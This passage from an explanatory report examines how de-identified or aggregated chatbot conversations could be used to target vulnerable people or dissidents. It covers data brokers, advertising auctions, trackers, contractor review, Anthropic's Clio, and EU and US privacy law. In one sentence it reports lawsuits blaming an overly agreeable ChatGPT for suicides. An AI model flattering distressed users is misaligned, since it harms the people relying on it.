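OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the most detailed account. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. According to the reports, 300 people worked on these operations in one province alone, and the teams used AI models running on their own computers to monitor and profile targets.

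OpenAI could not check all of this, but some of it matched public evidence. The user said that operators had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and such obituaries did circulate in August 2023. By the user's count, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them had received over 300 shares or comments.

All these projects drew on social media, travel bookings or police files, and none is known to have used its targets' chatbot conversations. The only chats involved were the operators' own, and OpenAI found out what they were doing from those. A government with the same access to its critics' accounts could learn just as much about them, including plans they would not post publicly.

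### Facebook and teenagers' moods

In May 2017 The Australian newspaper reported on a leaked 23-page Facebook document, written by two of the company's Australian executives, that covered users as young as 14. It explained how posts, comments and interactions could help show when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "a failure", according to The Next Web's *Facebook accused of targeting vulnerable teens with predatory ads* (2017). IAPP's *Leak reveals Facebook ad campaign targeting teens' emotional states* quotes the document's description of "moments when young people need a confidence boost".

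Facebook acknowledged that one of its researchers had done the analysis and that the company had shared it with an advertiser. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook said the work was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It added that the data were "anonymous and aggregated", that nobody had used them to target advertisements, and that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It admitted that the research had skipped the company's normal review process.

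Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook employee, has since alleged that the company went much further. According to a letter from the US senator Charles Grassley (2025) to Mark Zuckerberg, she claims that Facebook told advertisers when a girl aged 13 to 17 had deleted a selfie or used words that suggested depression, and that they then showed the girl beauty products or weight loss supplements.

Grassley also quotes internal messages that he says make the 2017 denial look misleading. In one, the policy executive Joel Kaplan asked whether the company really couldn't confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or mood. Its deputy chief privacy officer answered, "That's correct, unfortunately." The exchange is stronger evidence against the denial than for the allegation, because the privacy officer may have known of such targeting or may only have been unable to rule out that advertisers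 were doing it with ordinary tools.

It is documented that Facebook studied teenagers' moods and shared the results with an advertiser, but the targeting remains an allegation. Even if the research was as anonymous as Facebook said, we could conclude little from that about the risk to the teenagers, because Facebook also ran their accounts and sold the advertising space. An advertiser that learned when teenagers tend to feel insecure could have asked Facebook to show them ads at those times without knowing who they were.

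### Lists of people who are ill or in debt

Data brokers, which buy and resell personal information, offer a way to contact people, which pooled conversations do not. On December 30, 2025, California's privacy regulator fined a Texas broker called Datamasters $45,000. The Record reports that the company had traded in the names and contact details of millions of people with drug addictions or illnesses such as Alzheimer's. It also sorted people by political views, perceived race and banking activity.

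The data broker Datamasters sold health condition lists that included 435,245 entries for Alzheimer's and 133,142 in addiction categories, according to PPC Land's *California data broker fined $45,000 for selling health condition lists*. The fine was for failing to register with the state, and it comes to about ten cents for each entry on the Alzheimer's list alone. The regulator also ordered Datamasters to stop selling Californians' data.

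The data broker Datamasters was fined after selling information about Alzheimer's patients. Nobody has suggested that it knowingly sold to swindlers, but criminals had previously obtained data from at least three other brokers, according to Malwarebytes' *Data broker fined after selling Alzheimer's patient info*.

Some lists contain only guesses. *A Health Privacy Check-Up*, by the US privacy group EPIC, mentions a segment based on people's "likelihood of having anxiety". Hogan and colleagues found that the advertising audiences for sale also include people in financial hardship, in a category called "credit reliant".

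Someone could use these lists to connect a chatbot finding to real people, although the lists carry names and so are not themselves examples of anonymous data causing harm. Suppose a lender learns from published clusters that people caring for a parent with dementia often ask about quick loans. It could buy a broker's list of households affected by Alzheimer's and write to them without re-identifying any conversation. This is hypothetical, and it would work only if the finding matched a category that brokers sell.

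### What OpenAI can count

Chatbot providers already measure distress among their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentage of users who show certain signs of distress in a given week. The third column below applies those percentages to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had at about that time.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
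|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added. The suicide figure for messages includes implicit signs as well as explicit ones, while the figure for users includes only explicit ones. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Its system has to flag some harmless conversations to catch a useful share of the rare ones it is meant to detect.

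Anthropic has also examined its users' emotions, but the Oxford study in its 2026 pilot was about the tone of conversations, so the study's results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's counts of people in crisis.

OpenAI's figures describe very large groups and identify nobody. But to count users and not just messages, the company has to know which messages came from the same account. It calculated the published percentage from records that it can connect to people it could reach.

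OpenAI used this work to help them by training its model to recognize distress, making crisis hotlines easier to find and moving sensitive conversations to safer models. It estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. A health service could use the same percentages to decide how many counsellors to hire.

The ability to detect distress can also help sellers. Even OpenAI's rule against placing advertisements near conversations about mental health depends on recognizing those conversations. A company that can recognize them could also allow advertisements there without any new data.

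A smaller chatbot company already shows advertisements in such conversations. In March 2026 a reporter held more than 50 chats with DeepAI, claimed in each to be 12 years old, and raised subjects such as health, religion and immigration status. The Capitol Forum's *Privacy Policy* (2026) found that advertisements followed 45 of 52 prompts, and most closely matched the subject. When the reporter asked about treatment for depression, DeepAI advertised a $39.99 meditation course that promised to help end depression and whose page listed one previous student.

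This is a documented case of targeting by sensitive subject, although the child was invented and it isn't clear who placed the advertisements. Amazon said those for its Audible service were unauthorized. DeepAI's founder said the system matches products to what a user has just written and does not pass the messages to the brand. Because the system relies on the live conversation, de-identifying old ones would not affect this targeting.

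### Chat data on the market

There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone using de-identified chatbot conversations to target a vulnerable or dissenting group. The nearest documented practice is the sale of such conversations. The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats* reports that eight browser extensions, with more than eight million users combined, secretly copied people's chats with ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. Koi, the security company that discovered this, believes the data may have gone to outside buyers.

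Lee Dryburgh, an AI specialist, tested what a customer can retrieve from one such database, using a platform for businesses that want chatbots to mention their products. The database replaced each person's identity with a code but kept the full text of the conversations. SC Media reports that his 205 searches returned about 490 different prompts from at least 435 people. The prompts covered 20 sensitive categories, including mental health and financial hardship. Some contained names, birth dates or statements about immigration status, so the codes offered little protection.

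A buyer could search this database for people in debt or for undocumented immigrants. Dryburgh showed that the search works, but not that anyone had used it against these groups. Prompts that include a name would let a buyer contact some people directly. The buyer would have to re-identify the rest or use their conversations only to learn a pattern.

The lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring, because this kind of targeting would be hard to notice. The historical cases took a long time to surface even though they involved public institutions. The Havasupai learned about the research on their blood 13 years after giving the first samples, and the documents proving that the Secret Service was given census records were published 64 years after it requested them.

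By contrast, court cases have already cited conversations from identified accounts. A Washington Post review found 12 such public cases over two years, according to TechSpot. Investigators who already have a suspect can look for that person's chats, which is much easier than identifying someone from an anonymous collection.

### What a mistake costs

An error rate that hardly matters to an advertiser can be disastrous for a dissident. If DeepAI shows a depression course to someone who isn't depressed, the seller loses the price of an advertisement. Vulnerable people have most to fear from accurate targeting, which can lead a desperate person to spend money on a useless treatment.

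People can also be harmed by being wrongly identified as dissidents. The law enforcement user in OpenAI's February 2026 report said that police in China had arrested and interrogated a young woman on suspicion of posting a single pro-Taiwan tweet. OpenAI could not confirm the story, and nothing in it shows whether she wrote the tweet. If she did not, she was arrested and interrogated before anyone could correct the error. In the earlier example of a classifier run on a million users, police who did the same to everyone on its list would have arrested and interrogated 49,500 people who were not dissidents.

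A more accurate classifier would not always prevent such injustice. The 1940 tables were probably right about most people's ancestry. The government's mistake was to treat ancestry as evidence of disloyalty, and better data on where Japanese Americans lived would only have helped it remove more of them. The proposal for tracking Uyghur travellers had the further flaw of never defining "high-risk", so someone the police stopped at a station because of that label would have no way to show that it didn't apply to them.

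## What AI companies' policies allow

A chatbot company can rewrite its privacy policy without a change in the law, whereas the Census Bureau's promise of confidentiality lasted until Congress changed the law in 1942. OpenAI revised its US policy at least twice in 2026. These policies mostly limit what a company may do with a conversation while it is linked to an account. Many of the limits no longer apply once the company has de-identified the conversation or counted it in a total.

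OpenAI trains its models on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI generally keeps a conversation until the user deletes it and for up to 30 days afterward, or longer for legal or safety reasons. *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services* lists four reasons OpenAI's staff or outside contractors may read chats, which are to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason.

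The table compares these rules with practices at five other companies. The entries for Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI cover single practices, not whole policies. They come from Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026) and from tests of chatbot websites described in MediaPost's *Tracking Conversations* (2026) and IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*.

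| Company | Subject | Rule or practice | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training | Uses ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out | OpenAI, March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Human review | Staff and contractors may read chats for four reasons | OpenAI, undated |
| OpenAI | Advertising | Uses the current chat, and past chats if personalization is on | OpenAI, October 2026 |
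| OpenAI | De-identified and aggregate data | May use it for research and share it with third parties | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Human review | Reads chats of users who switch a setting on, after removing account identifiers | Constantin, September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Aggregate data | May publish findings from Clio | Anthropic, about November 2025 |
| Anthropic | De-identified interviews | May publish answers, depending on the participant's choices | Anthropic, about April 2026 |
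| Google | Human review | Tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats | Constantin, September 2026 |
| Google | Trackers | Gemini's website contacted no outside companies | *Tracking Conversations*, April 2026 |
| Meta | Trackers | Meta AI's website contacted no outside companies | *Tracking Conversations*, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Trackers | Copilot's website runs Clarity, Microsoft's own analytics tool | MediaPost, 2026 |
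| xAI | Trackers | Grok's website sent links to conversations to Meta's tracker | IMDEA Networks, 2026 |

### Where the limits stop

OpenAI's US policy lets the company "aggregate or de-identify" personal data "so that it no longer identifies you", use the result for research and product development, and share it with third parties. Deleting a chat does not remove a copy that OpenAI has already "de-identified and disassociated from your account" for training. If Marta Reyes left training on and a few months later deletes the chat containing her request for leave, a de-identified copy may survive, and she has no way to find it.

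Opting out of training should prevent that copy. However, OpenAI's general permission to aggregate data does not depend on that choice, so its statistics may still include data from users who have opted out.

An exception of this kind makes sense for published figures, because without it a provider might have to recalculate them all whenever somebody deleted a conversation, even though one conversation hardly affects a count of 10,000. The case is much weaker for a scrubbed log, which may still describe one recognizable person, but OpenAI's policy grants the same freedom for both.

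In return, OpenAI promises to "not attempt to reidentify the information, unless required by law". This restricts only OpenAI. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) contains the same promise and mentions no matching duty for third parties that receive the data. The promise also doesn't stop OpenAI from learning from the data. OpenAI could learn from scrubbed conversations how people in debt write, then look for the same pattern in live accounts, without re-identifying anyone.

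The US policy also says that OpenAI does not process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you", which might prevent some of this. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, the company doesn't explain which data it considers sensitive. A message about suicide presumably qualifies, but it is unclear whether a message about unpaid rent does. WIRED also found that the sentence about sensitive data had briefly disappeared from a revised policy in spring 2026. OpenAI called the removal an error and restored similar wording.

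Anthropic now gives people it interviews more say over publication than it gave the 1,250 professionals whose transcripts it released in 2025. For interviews since March 23, 2026, Anthropic may publish de-identified answers, or share them with researchers and journalists, according to the participant's choices during the session. It may also combine the answers with aggregated summaries of how the participant uses Claude. Publishing both together would give readers more clues to the participant's identity than the interview alone.

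### People who read the chats

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors cannot see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they read the conversations. The company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through.

OpenAI removes this information with a model called Privacy Filter. On the model's page, Constantin reports, OpenAI warns that it can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when a text provides limited context. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* promotes the model as going "far beyond standard tools". It may well do better than Presidio, the masking tool that left most of Wen and Li's traceable interviews traceable. But a tool that finds more names and numbers may still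 leave in details such as night shifts, a small town and a separation in March, which together can identify someone.

Reviewers may also see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user displayed above the conversation. Constantin reports that the summary sometimes includes the person's past uses of the chatbot and where they may live. In Marta's case, it could mention her son's blood disorder even if the conversation is a request for leave that never refers to him. Like the code U-4471, the summary links conversations that would be harder to trace on their own.

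The project is also meant to protect users. The contractors train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Cox cites lawsuits that partly blame an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT for several suicides, so careful human review could benefit the users whose conversations are most sensitive. Automated raters might share the chatbot's faults, so people have to check their ratings.

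How little users knew is harder to defend. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their chats. Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells people about human review. OpenAI answered only after the story appeared, and pointed to a help page. Its current help page describes the practice and asks people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. Someone who came to ChatGPT to talk about suicidal thoughts could follow that advice only by not having the conversation.

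A contractor on the project could notice patterns among distressed users, but would have to re-identify those users to reach them. OpenAI says reviewers have confidentiality duties and it logs their access. These safeguards make misuse riskier for the contractor, but a contractor who recognizes a conversation can still remember it.

### Trackers on chatbot websites

De-identification doesn't protect information that a chatbot's website sends elsewhere before anyone removes the identifiers. Many websites load trackers, which are pieces of code from other companies that measure visits and advertising. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues tested nine chatbot services for *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a study led from the IMDEA Networks institute in Madrid. They found 44 outside organizations across the nine services, and at least one advertising or tracking service in each.

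Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots, often with a persistent identifier, a code that stays the same from visit to visit. The recipient can learn a lot about Marta from a title such as "Leave request after separation" and can use the code to connect it to other websites she has visited.

Some services also send hashed email addresses, according to the institute's project page, LeakyLM. Hashing turns an address into a string of characters that is hard to reverse, but the same address always produces the same string. A company that already has Marta's address can hash it and identify her by finding the matching string.

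In *LeakyLM*, a critique of the institute's earlier report, ndurner points out that the institute's researchers had no evidence that trackers read the conversations. In the institute's report, only Grok and some versions of Perplexity had sent outsiders a link that could open the conversation. Perplexity appears to have removed one of Meta's trackers in April 2026. IMDEA Networks also found that TikTok's tracker on Grok could collect the exact text of messages.

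Bekos and colleagues mention class-action complaints against OpenAI and Perplexity over similar claims, which the companies' users still have to prove. OpenAI says it doesn't share chat content for marketing, but explains on another help page that it gives marketing partners cookie codes, IP addresses and hashed contact details so they can advertise OpenAI's own products. It also tells them basic facts, such as whether someone signed up for the free version. People can opt out.

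A website that contacts no outside trackers isn't necessarily more private. *Tracking Conversations* tested 20 chatbots and found 47 outside companies on them. It didn't count domains with the same owner as the chatbot, so it found no outside companies on Gemini or Meta AI, although Google and Meta run large advertising businesses. It also found that ChatGPT's website sends analytics data to chatgpt.com. Researchers can see that data leave the browser, but not what OpenAI does with it afterwards.

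### The logs in the New York Times case

OpenAI's policy describes de-identified data as no longer identifying anyone, but its lawyers argued that scrubbed conversations might still be traceable. The two positions are easier to reconcile if they depend on who holds the data. OpenAI has promised not to re-identify people, and it didn't want to rely on an opponent to refrain from doing so.

The courts dealt with this concern partly by restricting what the opposing side could do with the logs. In December 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to reconsider her order that OpenAI hand over 20 million logs. She found that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given that the logs would be de-identified and covered by a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*,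 2025). The decision therefore gives little support to the idea that de-identification alone would make the same logs safe to give to an advertiser or publish online.

Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* describes the publishers' later complaint that OpenAI removed too much. They say it made billions of redactions, which hid newspapers' names and journalists' bylines and made the logs hard to search. A program that removes personal names will tend to remove bylines too, and such details were among those the publishers most needed for their copyright case.

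On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI, accusing it of misdescribing "reservoirs" of logs that it had already de-identified and could search (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, Сизов (2026) writes that one such collection held about 78 million conversations. OpenAI had allegedly built it before the lawsuit and used it to study how far ChatGPT infringed copyright. The publishers had originally asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million.

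These are one side's allegations in a dispute. If the publishers are right about the 78 million, a provider can keep a very large number of de-identified conversations for a purpose few users would have guessed. OpenAI's policy would allow this, since it lets the company use de-identified data for research and analysis.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on November 2 that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI's use of their work was lawful. That ruling will be about copyright, and OpenAI had delivered the logs almost a year earlier, so even a complete victory for OpenAI could not undo the disclosure.

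### How ChatGPT selects an audience

More than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT by October 2026, and advertising was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Advertisers can describe relevant conversations or upload a customer list. They can also limit a campaign to a US state, a media market or a ZIP code, The Keyword reports. Customer lists can contain hashed contact details or the advertising codes on Android phones. These lists may soon become easier to use. *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* (Osmundson, 2026) relays a report that LiveRamp, which matches customer records between companies, will help businesses target people on ChatGPT.

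When several advertisements suit a conversation, OpenAI runs a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Its guide doesn't include a formula, but a common version multiplies each bid by the chance of a click. Suppose a lender bids $5 a click and 3% of people in this kind of conversation would click, while a furniture shop bids $8 and 1% would. The lender's advertisement is worth 15 cents a view and the shop's 8 cents. The lender wins and pays just enough to match the shop, about $2.67 a click. It benefits from appearing in conversations where people are unusually likely to respond, perhaps partly because they are worried about money.

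An advertiser can also ask OpenAI to optimize for a result such as a purchase or a sign-up, and OpenAI's system then tries to predict who will take that action. The system could learn from a lender's earlier borrowers that distressed people borrow late at night, even if the lender didn't know this and the system never labelled anyone as distressed. Advertisers can send OpenAI information about purchases to help measure results. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* finds some tension between this practice and OpenAI's promise never to sell data to advertisers. However, the promise concerns data going from OpenAI to advertisers, not purchase records that advertisers send to OpenAI.

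OpenAI bans advertisements near conversations about topics such as health, mental health and politics, but its examples do not include debt, separation or religion. OpenAI also refuses political advertising but accepts some financial companies that meet strict criteria. An approved lender might therefore be able to advertise beside a conversation about overdue rent. Ads should not appear beside Marta's request for leave, but they might appear beside a separate chat about her bills.

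Advertisers also receive totals for spending and results, and a total can be informative if the campaign is narrow. Suppose a lender asks to advertise in conversations about late rent in one ZIP code. If it gets 40 views in a week, it can infer that people there are probably having such conversations. The count would be a rough measure of how many, because OpenAI may interpret the request loosely, one person may see the advertisement several times and the lender may lose some auctions. OpenAI's guide mentions no minimum number of views for reporting a total. The army found the 1940 census tables useful because they contained this kind of local detail, though a lender would learn much less from 40 views.

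Users of the free and Go plans can turn off personalization so that OpenAI doesn't use their past chats to choose ads. They can also avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting tighter limits on the free one. In Europe, OpenAI asks for consent before personalizing ads. People who refuse but keep ads still see ones that match their current chat, and the Europe policy says the time of day may also affect which ads they see. The topic and the hour would be enough to pick out people who write about a separation after midnight.

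### The version of Clio that leads back to accounts

Anthropic's safety team uses a version of Clio that can link a cluster of conversations to the accounts behind it. The research version would be a poor tool for stopping abuse. If, as a hypothetical example, it dropped clusters with fewer than 50 accounts, it would hide a group of twelve accounts writing romance scams aimed at lonely people. Even if the scam were visible, nobody could tell which accounts to close. A filter built only for known scams might miss a new one. Protecting vulnerable people outside the chatbot may therefore require a way to trace its users.

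The same version could also reveal twelve people organizing a protest, and a government that obtained the results would have a list of them. The clustering method groups similar requests without distinguishing scammers from dissidents, so that judgment depends on Anthropic's rules and staff. Anthropic says it restricts who can see the results, but users can't verify this.

Clustering mistakes also matter more when clusters can be traced to accounts. In the 2024 tests, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, 30 misplaced ones would barely change a research summary, but in a safety investigation they could put up to 30 innocent people under suspicion. Anthropic's staff reviewed the election clusters further before removing accounts, which should catch many such errors. The company could reduce the risk by hiding account details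 until a reviewer had confirmed that a cluster showed abuse, and by letting outsiders inspect the access records.

On balance, there is a strong case for a tool that traces abuse to accounts, because a provider without one would leave victims unprotected. There is less reason to trust the tool, since its safety depends on the provider's internal controls. Even if Anthropic kept every promise about the research version, it could still find a group's members through the safety version.

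### Which steps the rules block

The table below applies the main rules to the three steps of targeting: learning a pattern, sorting people by it and reaching them.

| Rule or system | Learning | Sorting | Reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise not to re-identify people | Allowed | Allowed for live accounts | Blocked for people known only from scrubbed chats |
| OpenAI's ban on advertisements near sensitive topics | Allowed | Needed to enforce the ban | Blocked in that conversation |
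| Switching off personalized advertisements | Allowed | Limited to the current chat | Allowed |
| OpenAI's minimum of 25,000 matches for a customer list | Allowed | Blocks small lists | Allowed for large lists |
| Anthropic's research version of Clio | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Anthropic's safety version of Clio | Allowed | Allowed for authorized staff | Allowed for enforcement |

None of these rules stops a company from learning about a group. The research version of Clio is the most restrictive, because it gives staff no accounts to sort or contact. But that limit applies only to use of the tool, and Anthropic still has the conversations and a way to reach the people who wrote them.

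OpenAI's rules restrict advertisers more than they restrict OpenAI. An advertiser cannot read chats or see who is in an audience, but it can pay OpenAI to find relevant conversations and show its ad there. Google's and Meta's chatbot websites lack outside trackers, which keeps other companies from sorting or reaching users through those sites but doesn't limit what Google and Meta can do. Grok's leaks, by contrast, could give outside companies both a message and a code for the person who wrote it.

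The ban on advertisements near conversations about mental health probably protects Marta best. It works even if OpenAI knows who she is, because it restricts what the company does with that knowledge. But OpenAI could allow these advertisements simply by changing its policy.

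## Whether the law should regulate the data or the targeting

Lawmakers can limit targeting in two ways that a company cannot undo by rewriting its policy. They can regulate data about identifiable people and leave anonymous data unregulated, as most privacy law does. Or they can regulate particular uses, such as selling expensive loans to people in distress, regardless of what data the seller used. The EU now has both kinds of rule.

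### Where European privacy law stops

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26 in its preamble, a court or company deciding whether someone is identifiable must consider all the means that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out. Whether a method is reasonably likely to be used depends on its cost, the time it takes and the technology available. If nobody could identify the person by such means, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

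Regulating only identifiable data has practical advantages. A company can test its data before publishing them, and outsiders can check the result, as the laboratory at Imperial College London did for Anthropic. Nobody has to show that a release hurt them. Companies also have a reason to anonymize properly, because they can then use the data freely.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 on whose ability to identify people matters. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It passed 1,104 comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with a random code in place of each author's name, and only the agency could match the codes to people. Some commenters complained that nobody had told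 them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, explains that the Court rejected the supervisor's view that coded data are always personal data for everyone. If a recipient cannot undo the coding and has no other realistic way to identify the commenters, the data may not be personal data in its hands. But the agency still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them.

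A provider that gives scrubbed conversations to an independent research institute could be in the same position as the agency. The conversations might be anonymous for the institute but personal data for the provider, which would have to tell users that the institute receives them. But scrubbed conversations are less likely to be anonymous than comments on a bank's valuation, because people tell chatbots about their jobs and families.

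### Three tests, two items

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which propose a procedure for deciding such cases. The public could comment on the draft until October 30, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The table applies the draft's three tests to Marta Reyes's conversations under the code U-4471, and to a published summary saying that 10,000 distressed users often write after midnight.

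| Test | The data pass if | Marta's scrubbed history | The cluster summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of details is unique to one person | Fails, because few if any other users share her shifts, her separation and her son's illness | Passes, because it contains no individual records |
| No linkage | Nobody can match a record to another that is very probably about the same person | Fails if, for example, her family ran a public fundraiser | Passes, because there is no record to match |
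| No inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person | Fails, because a colleague could learn about her suicidal thoughts | Usually passes |

Data are anonymous if they pass all three tests and need further analysis if they fail any of them. Whether Marta's history is personal data could therefore depend on who holds it. It is personal data for the provider, which can connect it to her account. It is also personal data for a contractor who reads it on the provider's instructions, because the EDPB assesses such a contractor from the provider's position. Hiding usernames from OpenAI's reviewers therefore does not take their work outside the GDPR.

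An assessment of an independent recipient considers that recipient's own means of re-identifying people, which include hiring someone more skilled. A promise not to re-identify anyone helps only a little, because the EDPB does not treat a contract as equivalent to a legal ban. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, and advises companies to repeat their assessments from time to time.

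Two other parts of the draft would make it harder to call chat logs anonymous. First, if even one person in a collection is identifiable, the whole collection counts as containing personal data unless the holder handles the risky records separately. Wen and Li traced 43 of Anthropic's 1,250 interviews, so that collection would probably count as containing personal data. Second, under the draft, a company should not describe data as "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, which is stricter than the usual meaning of the word.

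The cluster summary can expose individuals in unusual cases. In the EDPB's example, a manager learns that everyone in a team answered a survey and that nobody rated the company's culture above 3 out of 5. The manager then knows that each member is critical of the culture, even though the results are aggregated. A summary saying that every chatbot user on one hospital ward wanted to resign would expose the nurses in the same way.

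The attack in *CLIOPATRA* could also make a summary fail. Under the draft, a technique counts even if it works on only one person, as long as the attacker can be confident it worked, and the attacker in that study usually could be.

### What the draft allows people to infer

Most findings about groups fall outside the GDPR because of the word "meaningful." The EDPB considers a conclusion about someone meaningful only if it could affect their rights or interests, relies on the data in question and could not come from general knowledge or facts about the general population. One way to check is to remove the person's records, produce the data again and see whether the same conclusion follows. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, so the European draft guidance contains, in substance, Bun and colleagues' argument about smoking and Mr S.

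In an example close to targeting, the draft describes a bank whose anonymized loan records show that people with a certain combination of attributes often fail to repay. The bank uses this pattern to classify a new applicant as high risk and could refuse him the loan, but the records are still anonymous because he was never in them. By the same reasoning, a published summary would stay anonymous even if a lender used it to look for distressed borrowers. The draft has no separate test for harm to a group.

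But the lender's guess about a particular person is personal data, so the GDPR applies to it. The EDPB regards people as identified, even without a name, if someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently. Its example is an advertising company that follows devices across websites by code. A provider that labelled U-4471 "distressed" to show her advertisements would be handling personal data. If Marta knew about the label, she could use her right under the GDPR to stop profiling for direct marketing, without having to prove harm.

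Recital 162 also says that nobody should use the results of statistical processing to support decisions about a particular person. This might restrain a provider that relied on the GDPR's special rules for statistics, but it probably does not restrain a lender that reads the published results.

### The dispute over the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have amended the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information did not count as personal for one organization merely because another could identify the person. It would also have let the Commission specify when coded data stop being personal.

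In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a joint statement with the EDPS from February 2026, the regulators argued that the new definition went well beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the law. They also opposed letting the Commission decide what counts as personal data, because that determines what the GDPR covers.

Some people want the law to define "personal data" more narrowly. *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), from CIPL, a think tank with corporate members, argues that reading the term too broadly diverts limited resources from the risks that matter to people. That concern is reasonable for harmless data that could be linked to a person only in theory, but it is less persuasive for chat logs, which researchers have traced to real people.

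EU governments rejected the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on October 21. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing wording and adds standards for pseudonymization. A Council paper describes a new article that would move parts of Recital 26 into the binding text and ask the EDPB to say when pseudonymization prevents others from identifying people.

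A September draft went further. It stated that coded data are not personal data for an organization that cannot identify the individual, according to *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026). That would have put much of the *EDPS v SRB* ruling into the regulation without changing the general definition of personal data. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) had complained that the governments were giving more power to the regulators whose broad readings had made reform necessary.

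None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides can negotiate. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers drafting that position, also opposes changing the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). A narrower general definition therefore looks unlikely.

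Another part of the governments' text, which may matter more for targeting, would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they had a "legitimate interest", though people could object. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the provision would presume such an interest for almost anything a company does with personal data in connection with AI. If noyb is right, a provider could use conversations linked to accounts to train a model to recognize distress, and would have less reason to anonymize the conversations first.

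### De-identified data in US state law

California's privacy law exempts data that a business cannot reasonably use to infer information about a particular consumer or link to one. The business must also meet three conditions:

- take reasonable measures to keep the data from being linked to anyone;
- promise publicly not to re-identify them;
- bind every recipient by contract to the same rules.

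Virginia sets similar conditions but asks only whether someone could link the data to a person, without mentioning inference.

OpenAI's public promise not to re-identify people fits this model, but in California the company would also need to bind recipients by contract before it could treat the shared data as de-identified. American states thus rely more on promises and contracts than the EDPB does. This makes the exemption easier to use, but how well it protects people depends on whether anyone checks that recipients comply.

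California also exempts aggregate information about groups of consumers, so the cluster summary would be unregulated there too. Its privacy law does cover inferences that a business draws about a consumer to build a profile, and Washington's 2023 health privacy law covers health information that a company infers about someone from other data. As in Europe, the law regulates the label on Marta's account but not the pattern behind it.

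### The case for regulating use

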